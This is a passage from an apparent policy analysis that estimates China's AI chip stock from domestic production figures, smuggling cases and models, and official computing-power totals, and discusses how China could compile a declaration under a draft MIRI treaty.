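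Even without a stockpile, unfinished chips would be spread across several companies on any given date. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, or 125,000 a month. If every part took as long to make as the memory, about 600,000 chips would be between wafer and final test.

### Counts by maker

ChinaTalk's tally of Chinese-made chips comes to about 904,000 H100e, with a 90% range from 560,000 to 1.1 million.

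| Maker and chip | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 201,800 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
| Enflame, Iluvatar, MetaX, Moore Threads and Biren | 195,000 | 36,700 |
| Total | 2,445,000 | 904,400 |

Huawei's chips make up about half of the count but 77% of the computing power, so errors in the other rows affect total computing power much less. Those errors could still matter for a search, since nearly 1.2 million chips from other makers are spread among many owners. ChinaTalk leaves out at least two small firms, Tsingmicro and Sunrise, which have each shipped at least 10,000 chips but publish no usable specifications.

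The Huawei figures come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), which combined estimates from several analysts. For 2024, the news outlet 36kr, the brokerage Bernstein and SemiAnalysis all put the number of 910Bs between 400,000 and 450,000, while the *Financial Times* reported 200,000. Epoch AI had used the lower figure in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* before adopting 400,000.

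The estimates for 2025 differ more. SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs, Bernstein expected 350,000 of each, and Bloomberg reported about 300,000 910Cs. You and colleagues settled on 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs because SemiAnalysis gives far more detail than the others. This is reasonable, but more than half of ChinaTalk's total therefore depends largely on one firm's estimate for the 910C. Using Bernstein's figures instead would lower the total for Huawei's 2025 chips by about 140,000 H100e.

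The US Commerce Department gave a much lower number for 2025, 200,000 Ascends of all kinds. You and colleagues suggest that it may cover only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. Such a count would be a sensible measure of what China can produce without foreign parts, but a baseline also has to include the chips with TSMC dies and Samsung memory.

ChinaTalk's Huawei rows match Epoch AI's totals for 2024 and 2025 exactly, so they seem to omit chips made before 2024. Epoch AI left out those years because few analysts covered them and it expects the vast majority of Ascends to be less than two years old. The missing chips probably add little computing power, measured in H100e, but a declaration would have to include those that still work.

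The conversion to H100e adds further uncertainty. Huawei has not published an 8-bit rating for the 910C, so You and colleagues assume that it is twice the 16-bit rating. Comparing the 16-bit ratings of the 910C and the H100 gives nearly the same rate, about 0.8 H100e per chip, but both comparisons use theoretical peak speeds. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so real performance is likely to be lower. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help.

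### Output in 2026

Chinese production has grown substantially since that tally. IDC estimates that Chinese makers shipped 1.65 million cards in 2025, including about 812,000 from Huawei and 265,000 from T-Head, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market*. The Huawei figure is close to SemiAnalysis's 805,000. Huawei shipped 572,000 more in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to IDC data in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

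That is about twice what Patel and colleagues had expected for all of 2026, although some of the chips may date from late 2025. They assumed no memory smuggling and no leftover foreign memory stacks, and they dismissed slower kinds of memory as unsuitable for the leading AI models. Huawei has since built a chip around slower memory.

The Ascend 950PR is one of two versions of the Ascend 950. Its memory is half as fast as the 910C's and is probably similar to the type used in phones and laptops, which CXMT makes in large quantities. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage when a model processes a user's request, which takes a lot of arithmetic but less memory traffic. The other version, the 950DT, has high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and suits the stage when the model generates its answer.

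Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Huawei Ascend chips, together equivalent to 880,000 H100s. The total is made up of 750,000 950PRs, 430,000 910Cs built with leftover foreign memory, and 320,000 950DTs. Of the 950DTs, 240,000 would use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and 80,000 smuggled HBM. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei also expects to ship 1.5 million.

An Ascend 950 equals about 0.5 H100e, compared with about 0.8 for the older 910C, partly because Huawei shrank the dies to get more good ones from each wafer. The 910Cs make up 29% of the units but nearly 40% of the total computing power. Applying the 910C's rate to all 1.5 million chips would give about 1.2 million H100e and overstate the total by more than a third.

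The 950PR also makes memory less useful for checking the total. HBM helps in counting AI chips because few companies make it and it has few other uses. But half of Huawei's 2026 chips don't need HBM, and ordinary memory is too common to trace. For these chips, the number of dies is a better guide, and that number depends on SMIC's yields.

Other makers are growing too. IDC's market shares for the first half of 2026 imply about 140,000 cards from T-Head, 100,000 from Cambricon, 80,000 from Kunlunxin and 60,000 from Hygon. Chips from these four makers average about 0.17 H100e each in ChinaTalk's tally, so the cards would total about 63,000 H100e for the six months. Newer models may well be faster than this average.

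DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts 2.12 million high-end Chinese chips for data centres in 2026, 136% more than in 2025. This implies about 900,000 for 2025, but IDC counted 1.65 million that year. DIGITIMES evidently excludes many of the weaker cards that IDC includes, so the two series can't be combined.

Adding ChinaTalk's 904,000 H100e, Epoch AI's 880,000 and about 130,000 for a year of output from the four other makers gives about 1.9 million H100e of Chinese-made chips by the end of 2026. That is about twice ChinaTalk's count, and reaching it would require Huawei to ship about 930,000 chips in the second half of the year, up from 572,000 in the first. If Huawei only kept up its first-half pace, the total would be nearer 1.7 million.

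## Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips are harder to count than Nvidia's legal sales or Huawei's output. They appear in Nvidia's revenue as sales to companies in places such as Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand, and the smugglers hide where the chips went next. Analysts therefore start from the cases that prosecutors and journalists have found and guess how many others were missed. Published ranges run from just under 200,000 to 1.6 million H100e.

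### From a lawful sale to a buyer in China

The first sale in a smuggling chain often needs no export licence. For years, companies in Malaysia or Singapore could buy Nvidia's best chips freely, so a smuggler only needed a buyer there who seemed to have a use for them. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes two methods. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in various countries and send them on to China. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company, order large quantities directly from Nvidia or a server maker, and forward some of the chips to China.

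Smuggled chips often pass through several countries and front companies on their way to China, with doctored export papers and false descriptions, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear*. Chinese sellers have told reporters that some shipments were relabelled as tea or toys. Brokers in China then sell the chips to the companies that will use them.

The largest prosecution so far concerns servers from Super Micro, a California company that builds Nvidia's chips into complete machines. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out the allegations against Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Steven Chang, who managed its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China, and told executives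 of a Southeast Asian company to order the servers in its own name. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them through its Taiwan site to the Southeast Asian company. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. False records named the Southeast Asian company as the user, and the group showed inspectors dummy servers.

That company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million of them went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. They say most of the rest went there too, because the company had nowhere to store or use so many. Grunewald cites reports that the Bangkok firm OBON received the servers. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred in total.

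In October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate the export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. The plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not show how much of the $2.5 billion reached China or prove anything against the other two defendants. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while Chang has not appeared. Super Micro is not a defendant, and it said in August that its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*.

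### The other cases

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists the public allegations from 2024 and 2025, except attempts known to have failed. The last column here shows where each case stood in early December 2026.

| Case | Chips | H100e | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro (New York) | 80,000 | 141,000 | One guilty plea, one denial, one defendant at large |
| Megaspeed (Singapore) | 50,000 | 111,000 | Under investigation; denies smuggling |
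| Aperia (Singapore) | 10,000 | 10,000 | Chief executive has pleaded not guilty |
| Li Ming (Singapore) | 5,600 | 5,600 | Charged |
| Five sellers | 9,266 | 9,221 | Known from press reports |
| Hao Global (Houston) | 1,776 | 1,776 | Plea deal |
| ALX Solutions (Los Angeles) | 1,600 | 1,600 | Prosecuted |
| Janford Realtor (Tampa) | 400 | 126 | Prosecuted |
| Epoch AI's rounded total | 157,000 | 282,000 | |

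Super Micro and Megaspeed account for nearly 90% of the computing power. Prosecutors have not charged anyone at Megaspeed with smuggling, and the evidence against the company is mainly that Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of its chips in an audit. Nvidia has since said it located "substantially" all of them. If that is right, the allegations total only about 171,000 H100e.

The Houston case is small but better established, because the plea deal specifies the chips believed to have reached China. The ring operated inside the United States and had tried to obtain about 7,000 chips, according to The Wire China. Prosecutors say workers at a US warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with labels for "SANDKYAN", a brand that does not exist. Prosecutors also allege that in Tampa, a property company that had never completed a deal bought the chips.

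More cases have emerged since Epoch AI drew up its list in April. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that in August, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips, including a senior Nvidia manager whom they called the central figure. The prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers entered China, which would be about 590 chips at the usual eight per server. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that in the autumn, US authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company over servers worth more than $300 million. At Super Micro's average of about $17,700 per H100e, that would be about 17,000 H100e. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes a plan to send chips through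 Thailand, but the department alleges only that the three defendants tried to obtain them.

A much larger claim has not reached a court. Grunewald cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is 50% more than the total on Epoch AI's list. The claim comes from two people who know the executive, and some of the chips may be ones Megaspeed bought.

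### Estimating from the chips that went missing

Epoch AI built two models of the total smuggled by the end of 2025. The first, the diversion model, starts from the allegations in the table and corrects them for chips that never reached China, for false reports and for smuggling that nobody has detected:

*smuggled total = alleged chips × share that reached China × accuracy of reports ÷ detection rate*

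For Super Micro, Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of servers reached China. For Megaspeed, it assumes between 0 and 50,000 chips. It also assumes that reports are about 80% accurate overall. It puts the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has come to light, at 25%, with a 90% range of 10% to 80% (a footnote gives 10% to 60%).

A simple estimate uses the midpoint of each range. Super Micro contributes about 106,000 H100e, Megaspeed 55,000 and the other cases 30,000, for a total of 191,000. Multiplying by 80% leaves 153,000. The middle column of this table divides that figure by different detection rates, and the outer columns repeat the calculation assuming that none or all of Megaspeed's missing chips are in China.

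| Detection rate | No Megaspeed chips | Half of them | All of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,090,000 | 1,530,000 | 1,970,000 |
| 25% | 430,000 | 610,000 | 790,000 |
| 50% | 220,000 | 310,000 | 390,000 |
| 80% | 140,000 | 190,000 | 250,000 |

Lowering the detection rate from 80% to 10% multiplies the estimate by eight. The dispute over Megaspeed, the second-largest case, changes it by less than a factor of two. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the simple calculation comes fairly close.

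The evidence for the detection rate is thin. Epoch AI took its figure partly from studies of other crimes, which suggest that about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud is detected. It argues that these are better comparisons than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. But tax authorities can audit anyone, while the US bureau that enforces export controls is small. CNAS estimates that the smugglers in three reported cases probably made more than twice the bureau's annual enforcement budget.

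If the known cases amount to 153,000 H100e, a detection rate of 25% would mean that about 460,000 more escaped notice. That is more than five schemes the size of Super Micro's, after the same discounts, or a very large number of small ones. Five such schemes would be hard to hide for long while several newspapers and governments are looking for them, although the Super Micro scheme ran for more than a year before anyone outside heard of it. Extensive small-scale trade seems more plausible. Large schemes are also more likely to be found, so the detected share of chips is probably higher than the detected share of smugglers. These considerations favour a rate somewhat above 25%, but they don't rule out a much lower one.

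### Estimating from the market in China

The second model is based on the resale market. Selling US-restricted chips is legal in China, so traders can advertise them openly. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors in online marketplaces, and a month later the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. One trader told the *Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time.

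Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips by multiplying the number of traders by the number of chips each one sells in a year. For 2024, it uses CNAS's ranges of 38 to 150 traders and 204 to 12,000 chips per trader. It then divides the result by the share of smuggled chips that traders sell, about 82%, to account for companies that arrange their own smuggling.

On a logarithmic scale, the middle values are about 75 traders and 1,565 chips per trader. Multiplying them gives roughly 118,000 chips, or 144,000 after dividing by 0.82. Without that correction, the lowest values give fewer than 8,000 chips and the highest give 1.8 million. The result is also skewed, because one trader with 12,000 chips sells more than seven typical traders combined.

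The inputs for 2025 are less certain because journalists published fewer counts of traders that year. Epoch AI widened its estimate of their number to 20–200. It also allowed for much larger traders from April to July, when the US government had stopped H20 sales. The *Financial Times* found that smugglers brought in at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips in those three months (summarised in PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*). One seller, Gate of the Era, reportedly handled about $400 million of that.

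For both years together, the resale model gives a median of about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Traders probably exaggerate, and a server may be counted twice if two of them advertise it or one sells it to the other before it reaches a user. CNAS searched three Chinese marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but it warns that the sellers' figures are patchy and likely unreliable. Traders who avoid both reporters and public websites would bias the count downward.

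### The combined figure

Every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then reach a user in China, so the two models estimate the same quantity. Epoch AI therefore averages their results rather than adding them, and gives more weight to the diversion model because indictments specify quantities. The median estimate is about 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would have been roughly a third of the AI computing power inside China at the end of 2025.

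The combined median is nearer to the resale model's 700,000 than to the diversion model's 530,000, even though the diversion model has more weight, because of how the averaging works. For example, if two models each give 200,000, 500,000 or 1.6 million with equal probability, both have a median of 500,000. But if a computer repeatedly draws one number from each model and averages the pair, the median of the averages is 900,000, because a high number raises the average more than a low number lowers it.

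Averaging also narrows the range, since the two models seldom give extreme results in the same draw. That would be justified if the models' errors were independent, but both rely partly on the same press reports. The *Financial Times* named Super Micro servers as popular on the black market during the same months that prosecutors say $510 million of them went to China, so some of the same machines are probably in both models. A more cautious method would pick one of the models at random for each draw. The median would then fall between 530,000 and 700,000, and the range would be wider than Epoch AI's published range.

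Epoch AI also considers it almost certain that more than 300,000 H100e reached China. That was reasonable in April, but it is harder to defend if Nvidia really has found Megaspeed's missing chips.

### CNAS and ChinaTalk

Two earlier estimates are lower. CNAS put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk added its own estimate for 2025 and arrived at 452,000 H100e in all, with a 90% range of 193,500 to 1.3 million. Epoch AI reran the numbers to compare them with its own:

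| | CNAS, 2024 | ChinaTalk, 2025 | Epoch AI, 2024 | Epoch AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 136,000 | 216,000 | 169,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e | 103,000 | 312,000 | 159,000 | 480,000 |

Much of the disagreement is about which chips were smuggled. For 2025, Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips is 30% higher than ChinaTalk's, but its estimate of their total computing power is 54% higher. Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips were Nvidia's newer B200s and B300s, and a B200 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100.

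ChinaTalk's total counts the 140,000 chips in CNAS's estimate as 140,000 H100e, although in CNAS's model about a third of them were A100s, which are much slower. Using 103,000 H100e for 2024 instead would lower the total to about 415,000.

The broad agreement among the three estimates is weak evidence that they are accurate, because they share inputs. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI took the number of traders and their sales from CNAS, so an error in CNAS's figures for traders would affect all three. Both later estimates also use the Super Micro indictment and the *Financial Times* investigation. Epoch AI received feedback on its work from ChinaTalk's author and from Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS estimate.

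The estimates are also sensitive to news. The Super Micro indictment raised the median 2025 estimate from ChinaTalk's model by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

### Customs data and government purchases

Trade statistics provide evidence that is independent of indictments and traders' claims. Malaysia imported $5.33 billion of graphics processors, the category that includes Nvidia's AI chips, from February to April 2025, according to TrendForce (2025). Most came from Nvidia, and the total equaled about 13% of Nvidia's expected revenue for the quarter. The import figures do not show how many of the chips stayed in Malaysia.

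One way to look for onward shipments would be to compare the servers that Malaysia records as exports to China with those that China records as imports from Malaysia. A smuggler has good reason to misdescribe a shipment when it leaves Malaysia, where officials may enforce the US rules, but much less reason when it arrives in China, which does not ban the chips. If the Chinese figure were much higher, smuggling might explain some of the difference. But legal trade can also produce a gap, because customs offices usually record imports by country of origin and exports by destination. A server made in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong could therefore count as a Chinese import from Malaysia without counting as a Malaysian export to China. Many servers also contain no AI chips, so even a large gap would not show how many chips smugglers had moved.

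Nvidia reports revenue by the customer's billing address, as TrendForce points out, so its published sales do not show where the chips end up. A sale billed to Singapore may involve chips that went to Malaysia, the United States or China.

C4ADS (2026), a study by a Washington research group, found in Chinese government records that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it also found 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and the mainland. The shipments were worth $13.4 million, an average of about $270,000 per shipment, or roughly the price of one server with eight H100s.

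These sums are tiny compared with the Super Micro case. C4ADS is almost certain that they understate the true volume, because it counted only chips named in the documents. Its findings are more useful for identifying who buys smuggled chips than for estimating how many there are.

### Official figures and Nvidia's denials

The figures US officials have given in court are much lower than the models' totals because prosecutors count only shipments they can trace. For example, the $510 million of servers that they say reached China comes to about 29,000 H100e at Super Micro's average price. That is a minimum for one scheme over a few weeks, not an official estimate of all smuggling.

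Nvidia denied for years that its chips were being smuggled into China. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he saw no evidence of AI chips being diverted there (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). By then CNAS's sources had described orders worth more than $100 million each. On 3 December 2026, Huang told a Senate committee under oath that he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled (NPR, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*). He maintained that Nvidia follows the export rules but cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain.

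Huang gave no total in that admission, so it hardly narrows the range, but it does rule out the lowest possibility, that the reported cases were mostly mistakes. Nvidia had a commercial interest in denying the smuggling, since evidence of it strengthens the case for tighter controls, but it also knows more than any outsider about who ordered its chips.

### What smuggling does to a baseline

Smuggled chips do not appear in records of sales to China. If the United States asked Nvidia for a list of its sales to Chinese customers, the servers in the Super Micro case would not be on it, because the paperwork names a company in Southeast Asia as the user. Labels are also little help when smugglers have removed or swapped them.

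The chips are also scattered. Harbin Institute of Technology bought a server with eight A100s in July 2025, and Beihang University bought a workstation with four in March 2026, according to *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers* (Tom's Hardware). C4ADS found purchases in Beijing, Shanghai, Xiamen, Kunming, Changchun and Nanjing. Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records for the data company WireScreen and traced a network of 374 companies and institutions, including army units, state-owned firms, shell companies and resellers.

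Even the owner may not have a clear record of its chips. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) describes restricted chips inside large orders that cover many products and suppliers. A state research academy acquired four A100s as part of a communications management platform, and Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s for the remote control of a container terminal. An official who searched such an institution's accounts for "AI chips" could easily miss them, so some chips would go undeclared by mistake.

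Many of these small holdings would not need to be on the list. Eight A100s are equivalent to about 2.5 H100e, far below the MIRI draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100e. But a server with eight B200s is equivalent to about 20 H100e and would have to be declared even by itself. The newest smuggled servers are therefore the most important to count, and they are also among the easiest to move because each is a complete cluster in one box.

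Information about who holds smuggled chips goes out of date quickly because the chips are resold. A broker who supplied 2,000 chips in 2024 may know the first buyer, but that buyer could since have sold them, rented them out or broken up the servers for parts. Some chips will also have failed. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service smuggled chips, and it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them, so smuggled chips may be more likely to be out of use than those China bought lawfully.

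An inventory could also count the same chips twice. Megaspeed rented servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, so a chip whose location is uncertain might appear in one estimate as rented computing power and in another as smuggled. The inventory has to assign each such chip to one place.

None of the three models covers 2026. If smugglers brought in as much computing power in 2026 as Epoch AI estimates for 2025, the total would now be about 1.1 million H100e, but smuggling may well have slowed. Police have broken up several large operations. In November, according to EconoTimes, the US Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Beijing's limits on the H200, however, encourage smuggling because they leave Chinese companies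 short of chips they could otherwise buy legally.

All the chips that Nvidia and AMD sold legally in China before the H200 amount to about 460,000 H100e. Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips spans nearly three times that amount, so China could declare either 300,000 or 1.5 million H100e of smuggled chips and still fit the estimate. Holders would have a reason to under-declare, because the serial numbers could lead US prosecutors to their suppliers, and an amnesty inside China would not protect suppliers in Singapore or California.

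## How China could compile its own count

Outsiders have to estimate China's stock of AI chips from sales figures, factory output and court cases. The Chinese government has better information. It already announces a national total for AI computing power every quarter, but without breaking it down by chip model or owner. A declaration would need far more detail than Beijing has made public.

### The official totals

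The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the National Data Administration (NDA), which oversees data policy, publish figures for "intelligent computing power", the capacity of machines for AI work. The figures are in exaflops (10<sup>18</sup> operations per second) or petaflops (10<sup>15</sup>). The last column converts the totals into an equivalent number of H100s, using that chip's 16-bit rate.

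| Date | Exaflops | Who gave the figure | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | MIIT and NDA | 1.61 million |
| End of March 2026 | 1,882 | MIIT | 1.90 million |
| End of June 2026 | 2,185 | MIIT | 2.21 million |
| End of June 2026 | 2,400 | National Institute of Data Development | 2.43 million |
| End of September 2026 | 2,592 | MIIT | 2.62 million |

An MIIT vice minister announced the 2025 total in January 2026 (China Daily, 2026), and the NDA repeated it in a report that June. The state news agency's summary of the report, *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (高, 2026), specifies 16-bit numbers. *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, 2026) gives the March total without a number format, but the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) gives the same capacity as 1.88 million petaflops at 16 bits. *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power,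 Humanoid Robots* (CCTV News, 2026) reports MIIT's announcement of the June total, which *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* (经济参考报, 2026) identifies as a 16-bit figure. *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026) gives no format for the September total, which presumably continues the 16-bit series.

The H100's 16-bit rate is almost exactly one petaflops, so a total in 16-bit petaflops is nearly the same as a total in H100e. This holds only if data centres report the chips' ordinary rated speed. Nvidia also advertises a rate twice as high for calculations in which half the numbers are zeros and can be skipped. If every operator had reported that rate, the 1,590 exaflops would amount to only about 800,000 H100e. If they had all reported the 32-bit rate, which for the H100 is normally 67 trillion operations per second, the total would be 24 million H100e, far more than anyone thinks China has.

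The government probably used 32-bit numbers in the past. The Fujian provincial government (2025) gives MIIT's total for the end of 2024 as 280 exaflops, of which 90 were for AI. MIIT later said that its June 2026 total was 177% higher than a year earlier, which implies about 790 exaflops for AI in mid-2025. China cannot have increased its AI computing power almost ninefold in six months, so the ministry must have changed its method. A government plan translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, set a 2025 target of more than 300 exaflops, 35% of it for AI. Comparing the 1,590 exaflops with the AI part of that target would wrongly suggest that China had beaten it fifteenfold.

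The totals also leave the number of chips open. The 1,590 exaflops could be 1.6 million H100s, 5.1 million A100s or 10.7 million H20s.

The two totals for June 2026 differ by about 217,000 H100e, nearly half of the computing power that Nvidia and AMD sold lawfully in China before the H200. The higher total comes from the director of a state research institute, who said that capacity had grown 50.9% since the end of 2025 (quoted in Internet Info Agency, 2026). MIIT's figures imply growth of 37% over the same six months. The institute may count more facilities, or count them sooner. China's agencies would have to agree on a number before the country could declare one.

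It is also unclear which facilities the totals cover. The NDA counts server racks only at facilities in use. If it treats computing power the same way, the totals exclude chips in storage. They probably also exclude military sites and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

MIIT's total rose by about 1,000 exaflops, or roughly 1 million H100e, in the first nine months of 2026. That is more than the 880,000 H100e that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in all of 2026. Other Chinese chips, smuggled chips and graphics cards may explain the difference, but some of the growth may also come from older machines that officials had overlooked.

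The think tank IFP has a higher estimate. It expects Chinese companies to have 4.6 million H100e at the end of 2026, with about 24% rented abroad and 22% smuggled (정, 2026, *중 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*). Excluding the rented chips leaves about 3.5 million inside China. If MIIT's total grows as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, it will reach about 3.0 million. The gap of about 0.5 million might mean that the official total omits around half of the smuggled chips, but errors in IFP's estimate could easily explain it.

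### From a total to a register

Until recently, the government lacked a clear picture of the country's computing power. In September 2026, the Xinhua article *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (周, 2026) listed an unclear count of resources (资源底数不清) among the sector's problems. MIIT had just announced that its China Computing Platform could monitor computing power nationwide, after linking the platforms of the 31 mainland provinces. The H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong would therefore be outside the system.

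According to *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (高, 2025), the NDA's own monitoring platform could monitor 857,000 petaflops at the end of 2025, or 54% of the official total. CGTN reports that the platform had connected 1.37 million petaflops by March 2026, about 72% of the total. Officials must have learned of the remaining 510,000 petaflops in some other way, probably from surveys or provincial reports.

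The platform monitored 1,129 facilities, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). If that number and the 857,000 petaflops are from about the same date, the average facility had around 770 H100e. A cluster just above the MIRI draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100e is much smaller, and the platform probably misses most clusters of that size.

The largest sites would be easy to list. MIIT counted 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each in June 2026, so at least 520,000 chips are at sites the ministry already knows. Provinces also keep their own counts. The Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) reports 284 operating data centres and 65.51 exaflops of AI computing at the end of 2025. Officials who can publish those figures presumably have a list of sites and could ask each operator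 for the model, quantity and serial numbers of its chips.

### Records that could test the replies

Operators will make mistakes, and some will lie, so the government would need to check their replies against other records. Local authorities have records of the data centres they approve, and grid companies have records of those they connect to the power supply. These records are good for finding large sites, but small ones are harder to spot. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts even before cooling. Sixteen need only 11 kilowatts, which would hardly stand out in an office building's electricity use.

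Purchase records work better for small holdings. Chinese businesses issue tax invoices through a state system, and customs officers record imported servers. Suppose a company in Hangzhou reports 640 H20s, but its invoices show that it bought 800. The company says 60 burned out and it sold the other 100 to a reseller. Officials can then question the reseller and trace those chips from buyer to buyer until they find a company that still has them or a sale without an invoice. The method fails for chips that were smuggled in under false labels, such as "tea", and sold for cash.

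Company accounts list servers as assets, though accountants may value an old server at zero while it still runs. Financing filings are useful because a lender that accepts servers as security wants them described accurately. Journalists already use such documents. According to EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner’s Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (2026), Bloomberg used Chinese government filings in November 2026 to link Dell servers with H800 chips to an AI company in Shanghai. Aperia, Nvidia's partner in Singapore, had bought the servers. Chinese officials could search all such filings, including non-public ones.

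Some holders would still be hard to find. Small resellers may keep a few servers in a back room for a month before selling them. Private investment funds use AI chips for trading, and they value secrecy (DeepSeek grew out of one such fund, High-Flyer). Most officials would not think to ask a company like the drone distributor that reportedly rented servers to Moonshot AI. A civilian ministry probably could not inspect military sites, so the armed forces would have to count their own chips and submit the result separately.

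### Compulsory reporting, purchases and the grey market

Appendix D of the MIRI draft describes how governments could find chips on their own territory. They would first legally require holders to report every cluster above the threshold. To find holders who don't report, they would collect several years of sales records from chipmakers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server makers such as Dell and Lenovo. Scher and colleagues consider these records very useful for finding clusters of 1,000 H100e or more, but only somewhat useful for clusters of 100 or fewer.

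For small clusters, Scher and colleagues rely more on paying people to come forward. A government could buy the chips, or let the owners keep them and offer cheap electricity for moving them to a monitored data centre. It would also buy broken chips at a lower price so that nobody could repair them in secret. They think such schemes could bring in a large share of the chips.

Buying chips in China would be expensive. Servers with eight H200s are on offer for more than 6 million yuan, so 100,000 of these chips would cost at least 75 billion yuan, or about $11 billion. A generous price would also attract newly smuggled chips from abroad. The government could limit the offer to chips in China on the baseline date, but it would need dated invoices or similar evidence, which smuggled chips often lack. The storage option avoids most of this cost and is probably the better choice for owners who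 are using their chips.

For the grey market, Scher and colleagues suggest that police pose as buyers or sellers, watch the repair trade and infiltrate smuggling networks. Chinese police would have an easier start, because the traders operate legally and officials could ask them for their sales records. Officials would have to ask before banning unregistered sales, because a ban would drive the traders into hiding.

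Even with all these methods, small clusters would take time to register. A timetable in Appendix D has clusters of 100 H100e registered at day 100, but those of 16 H100e only in the second year, long after Article V's deadline of 120 days. Appendix D's slower timetable seems more realistic, and under it China's first declaration would be incomplete even if everyone involved were honest.

### An amnesty

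China could add to the purchase schemes an amnesty for people who report chips by a deadline. This would be easier to arrange in China than in a country that prohibits the chips, since most owners have broken no Chinese law by having them. Some would still need protection, such as an importer who labelled servers as tea and so lied to Chinese customs and probably evaded tax. State-backed companies that bought Nvidia chips after regulators had steered them towards Chinese ones may also be reluctant to report theirs.

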